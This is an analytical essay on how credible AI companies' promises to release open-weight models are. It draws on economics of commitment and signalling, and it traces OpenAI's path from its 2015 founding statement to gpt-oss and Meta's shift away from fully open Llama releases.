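# Are AI companies' promises to release open-weight models credible?

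## What an open-weights commitment is and what makes one credible

An open-weights commitment is a public statement by an AI company or its head that the company will publish the weights of a named model or class of models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it without asking its maker. Companies in the United States, France and China have made such statements, some about one model and one date, others about openness in general. Some companies then published what they had promised, some published late or released something weaker, and some did not publish.

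Developers choose tools, start-ups choose suppliers and researchers choose employers partly based on these statements, so it matters how credible they are. Whether companies should release weights at all is a separate dispute, mostly about misuse. Since the 1950s, economists and political scientists have studied what makes commitments credible in the context of house sales, inflation and military crises, and much of what they found applies to AI companies too.

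### Weights, closed models and licences

An advanced model's parts include its training data, its code and its weights, which are the numbers that training sets. Training is very expensive, but copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the company has also published the data. A closed model is available only through its maker's own service or through partners the maker has chosen. Customers send text to the company's computers and get text back, but never receive the weights. A frontier model, open or closed, is one at or near the highest capability available at the time.

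Many companies say "open source" when they mean open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, avoids the phrase because in science and software it implies that outsiders can also see the code and the data. Someone who has only the weights cannot rebuild the model from scratch. So a company that promised "open source" and released only the weights has arguably delivered less than it promised, although most users will be content.

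Once a company publishes a model's weights, it is no longer the sole supplier. Any cloud firm can host the model, and customers can keep using a version the company would like to retire. They can also train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), which can remove its safeguards. The company can still earn money from the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges businesses for running them.

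A licence sets the legal terms for using the downloaded weights. The usual permissive licences are MIT and Apache 2.0, both borrowed from software. Under MIT, anyone may use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 gives much the same freedom and adds an explicit grant of patent rights, which a user loses by bringing a patent suit over the work. Neither licence restricts what people use the work for or how large a business they build on it.

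Other companies write custom terms, which may forbid certain uses, bar commercial use altogether, or require any business above a certain number of users to request separate permission. A model with such terms is still open-weight, since anyone can download it, but a firm planning to build a product on it has more to worry about. Custom restrictions are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. The restrictions probably affect large, law-abiding businesses most, and these are also the most likely paying customers.

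Size and age matter as much as the licence. A company can publish a small model and keep the large one, and *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) argues that lightweight or older models may serve only a limited set of applications. Age can be measured by the release lag, the time between a company first offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, estimated that the best open-weight models were roughly 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. A company that waits a year may therefore publish a model no better than those others already offer for free.

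### Three meanings of "commitment to openness"

Sometimes an "open-weights commitment" refers to a release that has already happened. The company can take down the download page, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so the credibility of the commitment is no longer in question for that model. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which discusses how the United States might reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI against them, uses the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes some later choice difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest worry that rival states could hardly verify such guarantees. Publishing weights is a small commercial example of a foreclosure guarantee, and it is easy to verify because anybody can download the file. But it forecloses very little, since the company can still keep its next model closed.

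Sometimes the phrase refers to a promise to publish a named model's weights by a specific date. This is the only one of the three meanings under which a company can visibly fail, because the weights are either available by that date or not.

An open-weights commitment can also be a general declaration of support, such as that openness is good for science or that the company believes in open models. No particular event would show such a declaration to be false. A company can make one in good faith and still release no open-weight models for two years.

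When a chief executive mentions last year's releases and says the company believes in openness, listeners can easily mistake this for a promise about next year's model. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, asks companies to separate explanations of their plans from binding commitments, a distinction few listeners will make if the speaker has not.

### The benefit comes first and the cost comes later

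A company benefits as soon as it promises to publish a model. Developers start to build around the model, press coverage is favorable, and it becomes easier to hire researchers who want outsiders to use their work. The drawback comes later, when the company publishes the model and rivals can host it at a lower price. By then the model may be worth far more than anyone expected.

A company can have good reason to promise open weights and then, on the release date, good reason to break the promise, even if its payoffs have not changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the goodwill from a promise is worth $8 million. On the release date, publishing the weights will bring in $6 million, keeping the model closed will bring in $10 million, and breaking the promise will cost $2 million in lost reputation. Promising and then publishing earns $14 million, against $10 million for a company that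 never promised anything, so the promise is worth making and keeping. But by the release date the company already has the goodwill, so it compares only the $6 million from publishing with the $8 million from breaking its promise, and it keeps the model closed. Developers who can work this out will not believe the promise, so the company gets no goodwill from it. The company earns $10 million, instead of the $14 million it would have earned with a promise it could not break.

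Economists call this time inconsistency, and the standard source is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They call a plan consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will be made the same way. They find that the best plan is often not consistent. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, and it may announce that it will not pay for dams. But once houses stand there, building the dams is the better choice, and people who foresee this build the houses.

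The other example, patents, is closer to AI. Inventors put money into research because they expect protection. Once the invention exists, society would do better to let everyone copy it, so a government that decided afresh each time would never grant the patent. With open weights, the firm is tempted to withhold access, whereas the government is tempted to grant it, but the order of events is the same. Other people invest their money because of an expectation, and the party that raised the expectation then decides whether to meet it.

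Kydland and Prescott's policymaker is honest, far-sighted and serves an agreed social goal, but still faces the time-inconsistency problem. So a broken promise is weak evidence that the company was lying when it made it, and the sincerity of the person making the promise is weak evidence that the company will release the weights.

The value of keeping a model closed also depends on competition. Xu and colleagues model a developer that sets its fee and its degree of openness (a broad measure that covers documentation and tools as well as weights) before a rival enters the market. The most profitable choice depends on how much its business customers learn from using its particular model. If they learn little, they will leave when the rival appears, so the developer does best to open fully and charge a high fee before then. If they learn enough to make keeping them worthwhile, the developer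 restricts openness to make switching harder. If they learn even more, the developer cuts the fee and opens up again, though only partly. When a company promises openness two years ahead, the value to it of keeping that promise therefore depends on market conditions it has not yet seen.

Patell and Guest describe two related reasons why early assurances fail. They are discussing states, so applying their argument to companies is an analogy. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain an actor today may look trivial once the actor has become much stronger. A company trailing its rivals may badly need the goodwill of outside developers, but that goodwill matters less once the company has a frontier model that customers will pay for on any terms. The type shift problem is that the actor itself changes. In formal models of signalling, a government's underlying aims are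 usually fixed, but in practice officials leave and those who remain change their minds. Companies also replace their chief executives and take on new investors.

A company will still keep its promise to publish a model when the benefit of publishing plus the penalty for breaking its word exceeds the value of keeping the model closed. That can easily be true for a firm that earns its money from hosting, or for a model that has been overtaken and no longer sells. A promise to publish an old model is therefore more believable than a promise to publish the newest one, but worth less to those who receive it. Patell and Guest note that in game theory a commitment is credible exactly when keeping it will be rational at the time. But if publishing will be in the company's interest at that time, observers could have predicted it from the company's business without any promise.

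*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how AI companies treat voluntary promises. It scores 16 companies on the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration on safety testing, security and public trust. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public documents showing that each had been met. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator means only that the researchers found no public proof, so the true record may be better. Still, these were well-publicized promises to a government, and the companies faced no formal penalty for falling short. An open-weights promise has the advantage that outsiders can check whether it has been kept without the company's cooperation.

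### Binding oneself

A company that will be free to choose later can make its promise more credible by giving up some of that freedom now. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic treatment of this idea. It describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to convince the seller that he will not pay more than $16,000. Merely saying so will not work. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. His claim is then true, and the seller can see that it is. Schelling's tactics all rest on the power "to bind oneself", and they work only if the step is irreversible and the other side knows about it.

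A promise is more credible when the company making it can be sued for breaking it. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling explains that it is a privilege because nobody can safely lend to or sign a contract with a company that can't be sued. A company that announces a release on social media usually hasn't taken on that liability.

That leaves reputation, which Schelling also treats as a pledge. It works only if the public knows both what the company said and what it then did, and if there are later dealings in which a bad reputation would hurt the company. Open-weights promises meet these conditions fairly well, since the statements are public and most AI companies expect to launch another model within months. Schelling also suggests dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can test the other at little risk. A company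 that publishes a run of minor models on schedule builds trust this way. Power shift is again the weak point, because a good record on models worth little does not show what the company will do with one worth a great deal.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that carries no extra penalty for the speaker if it is false. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the subject, it can convey everything the speaker knows if speaker and listener want the same thing, but it conveys nothing if their interests are exactly opposed.

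Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses the cases in between. The speaker can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and further assumptions about the two parties determine how coarse the ranges are. In a simple version of their analysis, with invented numbers, a company knows the true chance that it will publish a model, and developers know only that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The company would always like them to act as though the chance were 0.1 higher than it is. It then has at most two believable messages, roughly "unlikely" for chances below 0.3 and "likely" for chances above. Developers who hear "likely" should assume a chance of 0.65, the middle of the upper range. They can't believe a more precise statement, because the company would always exaggerate the chance. If it wanted to inflate the chance by 0.25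 or more, developers would learn nothing from its statements. On this analysis, a vague announcement carries a little information, and a precise percentage from the same company carries no more.

A costly signal is an act that is easier for a sincere company than for an insincere one, so it is evidence of sincerity. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of applicants is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. A level of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with education of at least y* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, that raise exceeds the cost of education for the more productive group but not for the less productive group. Education then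 separates the two groups perfectly, even if it teaches them nothing.

For companies, the signal's benefit must exceed its cost to a sincere firm but be less than its cost to an insincere one. Otherwise, either both kinds of firm send the signal or neither does. Spence also stresses that the cost must differ between the two, and that a high cost alone is not enough. A lavish launch event is expensive, but it costs the same whatever the company intends. Publishing the weights of a good model costs much more for a firm that plans to sell exclusive access than for one that earns its money from hosting and support.

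Real signals separate sincere companies from insincere ones imperfectly, but we can calculate how much a signal should change an observer's belief. Suppose, as an invented example, that an observer thinks a company is 50% likely to be sincere, meaning that it intends to keep publishing its models. Suppose also that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would put out a statement praising openness. Out of 100 such companies, 45 sincere ones and 40 insincere ones would make the statement, so if the company makes it, the observer's belief should rise to 45/85, or about 53%. If the company instead does something that 60% of sincere companies and 5% of insincere ones would do, the observer's belief should rise to 30/32.5, or about 92%. An observer who started at 20% should move to 22% after the statement, or to 75% after the other act.

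The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 90 to 80 in one case and 60 to 5 in the other. Sincere firms also perform the costly act less often, and two in five never do, so its absence does not prove bad faith. An observer who was 50% confident that a firm was sincere should lower that to about 30% if the firm does not perform the costly act.

In common speech, "signalling" usually means empty publicity, but in economics it means an action that is informative because not everyone would take it. Rob Henderson's *There's nothing wrong with signaling* uses the word for both, with cheap talk as one kind of signalling and costly signals as the other. So asking whether a company's promise is "credible or just signalling" may present a false choice. A release arranged by the marketing department can still be a signal in the economist's sense and good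 evidence.

A signal also differs from a commitment. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars of international relations often confused the two until Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separated them. Leaders can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, for instance before an angry public, or they can sink costs by spending money now, for instance to mobilise troops. Sunk costs reveal what a leader already wants, while tied hands change what the leader will want when it is time to follow through. In Fearon's game, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, replied that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, since it costs money and improves the odds in a war, and that bluffing becomes possible again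 in a model that allows for this.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies these ideas to AI, and one of its case studies is private companies' release of language models. The brief sorts costly signals into four kinds. The table restates them for open weights, with made-up examples in the last column.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the bill? | Example for open weights |
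|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | Yes, to nothing | The chief executive names a model and a date in front of customers and staff |
| Sunk cost | At once | No | The company builds tools for outside users before the release |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | The company takes on years of upkeep for its earlier open models |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a chance to recover it | Yes | The company deposits money that it gets back on publication |

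Patell and Guest are sceptical of sunk and installment costs as reassurance. An actor that plans to break its promise has a lot to gain from being believed, so it will readily accept a cost that does not depend on what it does later. The objection has some force for AI companies. Money spent on training a model shows that the company wants a good model, but it would have spent much the same on one it meant to keep closed. Only the part of the spending that would be wasted if the weights stayed private is evidence that it will release them. Tied hands and reducible costs avoid this problem, but they have to be large enough to affect the company's decision when it is time to release the weights.

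### Escape clauses and the five outcomes

An escape clause is wording that lets a company withhold a release without formally breaking its promise. "If safe" and "when stable" are typical. Schelling, writing about threats, observed that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less believable, and the same surely goes for promises. One of his examples is from 1950, when the agency in charge of American aid to Europe announced that it would give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The plan was not very convincing because the agency had not fixed the base figures, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut. A promise to publish "as much as we responsibly can" has the same defect, since it sets no baseline for judging whether the company kept it.

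Some conditions are legitimate, however. Özcan and colleagues argue that companies should publish advanced models only after evidence that the risks are manageable, and AI Lab Watch wants companies to make commitments that depend on specified warning signs. A company that agrees will have to attach conditions to its promise. The credibility of those conditions depends on whether the company stated the test beforehand and whether anyone outside the company can see the result. A promise to publish "unless the model exceeds this score on this test" leaves the company little room, while a promise to publish "if it is safe" lets the company decide, especially since, as Özcan and colleagues note, the industry has no common standard for when an advanced model is safe to release. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in the White House commitments, which were often too vague to score as written.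 They recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show it complete.

Once a company has promised a release, the promise is in one of five states at any given time:

- **Kept:** the company released the weights as stated.
- **Kept late:** it released them after the stated time.
- **Kept in part:** it released something weaker than it had promised, for example a smaller model or the same model on more restrictive terms.
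- **Lapsed:** the deadline passed without a release.
- **Pending:** the release is not yet due.

These outcomes describe what happened to the weights, regardless of any exceptions in the promise's wording. If a company promised to release a model by March "if safe" and didn't, the promise has lapsed, even if the company broke none of its terms and had good reasons. If the company releases the model later, the promise counts as kept late. A promise with no date can't lapse, so it may stay pending for years, which is reason for suspicion. A general declaration of support for openness has no outcome.

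## OpenAI: from the 2015 founding statement to gpt-oss

For years, critics have accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of betraying the "open" in its name. The company did become much less open after 2019, but its founders promised less than many people remember. It has publicly committed to releasing the weights of a new flagship language model only once, in 2025, and it released them after two delays.

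### What the founders promised in 2015

OpenAI began on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, the former Google researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Sam Altman, who is now its chief executive. In the announcement, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, for example as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

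That list leaves out weights, but they mattered less then. A typical model in 2015 was small and did one job, so a competent university group with the paper and the code could usually train its own copy. Outsiders now cannot afford the training. A reader of the announcement in 2015 could fairly have concluded that OpenAI would give away everything of value, although it had promised only to share its patents and to encourage its staff to publish.

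Press coverage was sympathetic but stayed close to the announcement's wording. The Next Web reported that OpenAI would encourage researchers to share their work openly. Fortune (2015) contrasted OpenAI with laboratories that publish papers but ultimately follow commercial interests. The founders wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a line that appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). This could mean that everyone would get the models, or only that everyone would get to use them. The words "possible safely" have also given OpenAI an escape clause since its founding.

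The wording closest to a promise of weights is in the mission statement in OpenAI's US tax filings. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings year by year and found that early versions included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". OpenAI deleted this in 2018. Sharing capabilities could well mean sharing trained models, but the sentence expressed only a wish, and very few people read a non-profit's tax filings.

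All of this counts as a general declaration of support for openness, so it has no outcome.

### The 2016 email and the 2018 Charter

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He was worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so fast that nobody has time to react. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, he argued, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

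Sutskever added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for recruitment in the short term, and possibly the medium term. Early promises are unreliable when, as here, the benefit comes first and the burden of keeping them comes later. Kydland and Prescott's policymaker is honest, but OpenAI's founders expected from the start to change course, and the researchers they were recruiting didn't know that. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job in 2016 because OpenAI would publish everything would surely have wanted to know it, though the founders' safety argument may still have been sincere.

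The public saw the email in March 2024, when OpenAI published it to rebut Musk, who had sued over the founding promises. OpenAI argued that Musk had understood that the mission did not require it to open-source its most advanced AI. The email is good evidence that he understood this, but it doesn't show that the public did, and if anything it suggests that the public did not.

From April 2018, anyone relying on OpenAI's 2015 announcement had public warning that OpenAI would probably publish less. That month, OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a short statement of principles, that it was publishing most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future, while it shared more of its work on safety, policy and standards. Clark (2018), testifying for OpenAI to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives the same month, closed with the Charter's text.

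The Charter's forecast was accurate but incomplete. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it left out the model's size, design and training method, citing competition as well as safety. OpenAI had talked in 2015 about publishing its research, and it eventually stopped doing so, partly because of competition, which the Charter had not mentioned as a reason.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

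GPT-2 was the first OpenAI model whose weights many outsiders wanted and could not get. OpenAI announced this text generator on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions over the following months. A model's size is its number of parameters, which in practice means its number of weights.

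| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its approach again in six months and had not set a release deadline. It published the full weights after almost nine months and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Its caution also became less effective over time, since two computer scientists from Brown University trained and published their own copy of the full-size model in August. Still, OpenAI gave a safety reason, set a date to revisit it, and then released everything. It followed roughly the same course in 2025.

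OpenAI handled GPT-3 differently. It described the model in a paper in May 2020, gave selected customers paid access from June through an API (an interface that lets their software send text to OpenAI's computers), and never announced a date for releasing the weights. With 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. OpenAI said that it needed the revenue, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that keeping control would let it cut off abusers. In September it licensed the model exclusively to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion the year before. By then OpenAI had also set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit. This is a clear case of what Patell and Guest call a type shift, because OpenAI had investors and customers when it decided about GPT-3 but not when it wrote the 2015 announcement.

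OpenAI did keep publishing the weights of some specialised models. On Hugging Face, the website where most developers download open models, it lists CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. Newspapers that later called gpt-oss its first open model since GPT-2 were therefore right only about language models. Most of the models OpenAI gave away were not ones it hoped to sell widely.

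In an email on 1 October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a language model about as good as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", referring to Stability AI, then a prominent maker of open models. He thought it would help to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit (Willison, 2026). In messages from the same year, Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show.

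OpenAI published no such model in the next two years. The plan was private, so this doesn't count as a broken promise. The plan does show that OpenAI's leaders saw open weights partly as a way to hurt competitors. For that purpose, they need only publish a model good enough to undercut competitors' products, and have no reason to publish their best one.

### The 2025 promise

By January 2025, OpenAI was under pressure from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just published R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. Developers were comparing R1 with OpenAI's best models. On 31 January, a Reddit user asked Altman about releasing weights. He answered that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added, fairly candidly, that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest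 priority at the time. Headlines usually left out this last part, but Willison quotes the answer in full.

The commitment came two months later, on 31 March. According to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025), Altman said that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning capabilities "in the coming months", after talking to developers about how to make it useful. He also promised not to bar companies with very many users, a criticism of Meta's licence. Fortune (2025) called the plan "a pretty big about-face". OpenAI raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion the same week, so it probably did not need the goodwill from this promise to stay in business.

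The Decoder reported that OpenAI would test the model before releasing it, using both internal teams and outside experts, under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said that it would not release any model that might pose catastrophic risks, and named hostile fine-tuning as a particular concern. This condition is a better escape clause than a bare "if safe", because OpenAI had written down its risk levels beforehand. But OpenAI would run the tests, interpret the results and decide whether to release the model.

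Developers came to expect the model in June. On 10 June, Altman wrote on X that it would arrive later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time. He didn't mention safety. On 11 July, he wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the following week but would wait, for an unspecified time, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He added that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them, and that this was new for the company.

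On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download from Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. Fortune (2025) quoted Altman describing them as "the result of billions of dollars of research". The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active at any moment, and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one can run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) used "open-source", a broader term than the "open-weight" on OpenAI's help page, which explains that surrounding tools may remain proprietary. OpenAI also attached a usage policy, which Apache 2.0 does not require, but set no limit on the size of a user's business.

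OpenAI therefore kept its March promise. It had said "in the coming months", and a little over four months later it released a reasoning model with open weights and a permissive licence. If we treat the June date as the promise, OpenAI kept it about five weeks late. The March wording is the fairer basis for judging OpenAI, since Altman announced it formally and people knew of the June date mainly as an expectation. But a developer who had planned a product launch around June could fairly complain that the March promise was too vague to be useful.

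### How good the released models were

Heath reported in *OpenAI releases a free GPT model that can run on your laptop* that the larger gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-120b, performed similarly to o4-mini, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. That is roughly right for mathematics and general reasoning, but the open model was somewhat weaker at programming. By OpenAI's own figures, gpt-oss-120b scored about 62% and o4-mini about 68% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software bugs.

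Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which scored about 75% on the same test and replaced o4-mini for most ChatGPT users. For those two days, gpt-oss was close to one of the models OpenAI sold in ChatGPT, and after that it was clearly a generation behind. This was probably deliberate, since the open model could compete with DeepSeek's without drawing away many paying customers, who would want GPT-5. The gpt-oss models also handle only text, and OpenAI does not offer them in ChatGPT or through its API.

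Still, gpt-oss was a substantial release. It came out less than four months after an equivalent closed model, a shorter lag than any in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the gap between open and closed models. It has also had users. In April 2026, Hugging Face showed about 7.4 million recent downloads for the smaller model and 4.3 million for the larger.

### Was safety the real reason for the July delay?

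OpenAI had several possible motives for the July delay. The model might not have been good enough, especially compared with Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on the day Altman announced the delay. Some observers suspected a connection. OpenAI might also have wanted to release the model close to GPT-5's launch, so that it would compete with OpenAI's products for as short a time as possible. Or the company might have doubted whether to release the model at all and used safety as an excuse.

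The release itself rules out that last possibility. For the rest, the best evidence is a risk study that OpenAI published on the same day as the models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become in biology and cybersecurity if someone with bad intentions trained it further, and compared the result with closed models and other companies' open-weight models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model before GPT-5. OpenAI rated o3 below "High", the level at which its framework begins to require special safeguards. gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI said that these results contributed to its decision to release the models.

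The study addressed the danger that Heidecke had named in the spring, more than three months before the delay. That danger is specific to open weights, because a company that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse and withdraw access. So OpenAI did not invent the concern in July to cover a late product. Altman's behaviour in June also supports this conclusion. When the research team needed more time, he said so, though he could have cited safety if he had wanted an excuse.

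However, the study is weaker evidence about the reason for the delay than it first appears. OpenAI had already announced in the spring that it would test the model, so it would probably have published something similar even if it had delayed for another reason. It had planned the tests since March and should have left time for them, so it is odd that it discovered a need for more a few days before the launch. Bad planning explains this about as well as a hidden motive does, particularly since OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model in six years.

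Safety was probably a real reason for the delay, though perhaps not the only one. Whether it was a pretext matters less because the delay lasted only about three weeks; it would matter far more if the delay had been indefinite. The delay was tolerable because OpenAI ended it quickly and published its reasoning. But the July announcement gave no end date, and nobody outside the company could have known then that it would do so.

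### After gpt-oss

OpenAI has published several more sets of weights since August 2025, all for narrow purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), dated 29 October, announced the release of two versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to check text against a written safety policy, again under Apache 2.0. By April 2026 OpenAI's Hugging Face page also included circuit-sparsity, a small research model with 0.4 billion parameters. On 22 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text.

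These releases are useful to developers, but they don't amount to a successor to gpt-oss. As of August 2026, OpenAI's help page still presented the two original models as its open-weight models for general use. OpenAI listed nine releases between 9 July and 4 November 2026, including GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and none was an open-weight model. Its *Product News and Updates* announced no open-weight models between 21 October and 10 November either.

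OpenAI doesn't seem to have promised a successor either. Its leaders have instead made general statements. In July 2026, Altman said that he wanted the United States to win in both open-source and proprietary AI, according to 杨 in *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI also signed that month's industry letter against restrictions on open weights, which required little of it. It did not join the alliance that the chipmaker Nvidia formed a few days later to share open security tools and models, as Shivam reported in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI was also privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices put pressure on its own. A company could consistently want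 to restrict Chinese models and still publish its own, but the lobbying suggests that OpenAI's support for open weights depends on who releases them.

The gap between OpenAI's open and closed models has grown. Its best closed model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026 and sells through ChatGPT subscriptions and its API. If gpt-oss-120b is about as good as o4-mini, developers who want OpenAI's weights can get roughly what its customers were using in April 2025, 19 months before Astra's launch. In August 2025 they were less than four months behind. The difference in capability is probably larger than these dates suggest, because models have improved faster in 2026 than before.

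In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above "High". It wrote that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same cybersecurity rating and is rated "High" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). The gpt-oss models did not reach "High" for cybersecurity or for biology and chemistry, even after OpenAI's researchers deliberately tried to make them more dangerous.

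These ratings give OpenAI a serious reason to withhold its best model. Its safeguards for Astra include monitoring users and filtering dangerous requests, and OpenAI could do neither for people running the weights on their own computers. Under the condition Heidecke stated in 2025, OpenAI should not publish Astra's weights.

But safety cannot explain all of the company's restraint. When it published gpt-oss in August 2025, it still kept GPT-3 closed, although GPT-3 was five years old and much less capable. The reasons may be innocent, such as licensing terms, the work of preparing a release, or a lack of demand for an obsolete model, but none of these has to do with catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also publish a new general-purpose model well below Astra's level, just as gpt-oss was well below GPT-5's. Whether it does will probably depend, as it did last time, on how much it is losing to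 rivals' open models.

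## Meta: Llama, Muse Spark and the closed Muse Wonder

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, now has much the same policy as OpenAI, but reached it from the opposite direction. Until 2025 it published the weights of its best language models, under the name Llama. It now publishes models somewhat below its best and keeps the strongest for its own products. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has explained his reasoning at length throughout, so his statements can be compared with what Meta released.

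### The 2024 essay

On 23 July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open-source AI the same day. He wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He meant open weights, since Meta did not release Llama's training data.

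Zuckerberg's essay was more believable than OpenAI's founding announcement because developers could download Llama 3.1, Meta's best model, the same day. He also argued that giving Llama away cost Meta little revenue, since it made its money from advertising and did not sell access to models. But that reason held only as long as Meta did not want to sell models.

Zuckerberg had also left himself room to stop releasing open models. In a podcast interview that April, which Dataconomy quotes, he said that the models' capabilities might one day change in kind, and that if "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". This condition came with no test and no outside judge. The essay itself only declared general support for open source. Developers who built on Llama could still reasonably expect the next version to be open too, and for a while new versions were.

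### Llama 4 Behemoth and the 2025 memo

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights. It also previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which it was still training and had used to teach the smaller two. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* quotes Meta calling it "one of the smartest LLMs in the world". In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In July, the New York Times reported that Meta's staff had stopped testing Behemoth and that the leaders of its new AI group were discussing a closed model instead. Meta never published Behemoth's weights.

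It is hard to call Meta's failure to release Behemoth a broken promise. Meta had presented the model as the largest member of an open family, but it set no release date. It did not sell Behemoth as a closed model either, and the likeliest explanation is that the model was disappointing. Still, anyone who had planned around the preview did not get the model.

Critics judged Llama 4 harshly, and within about two months Meta had invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

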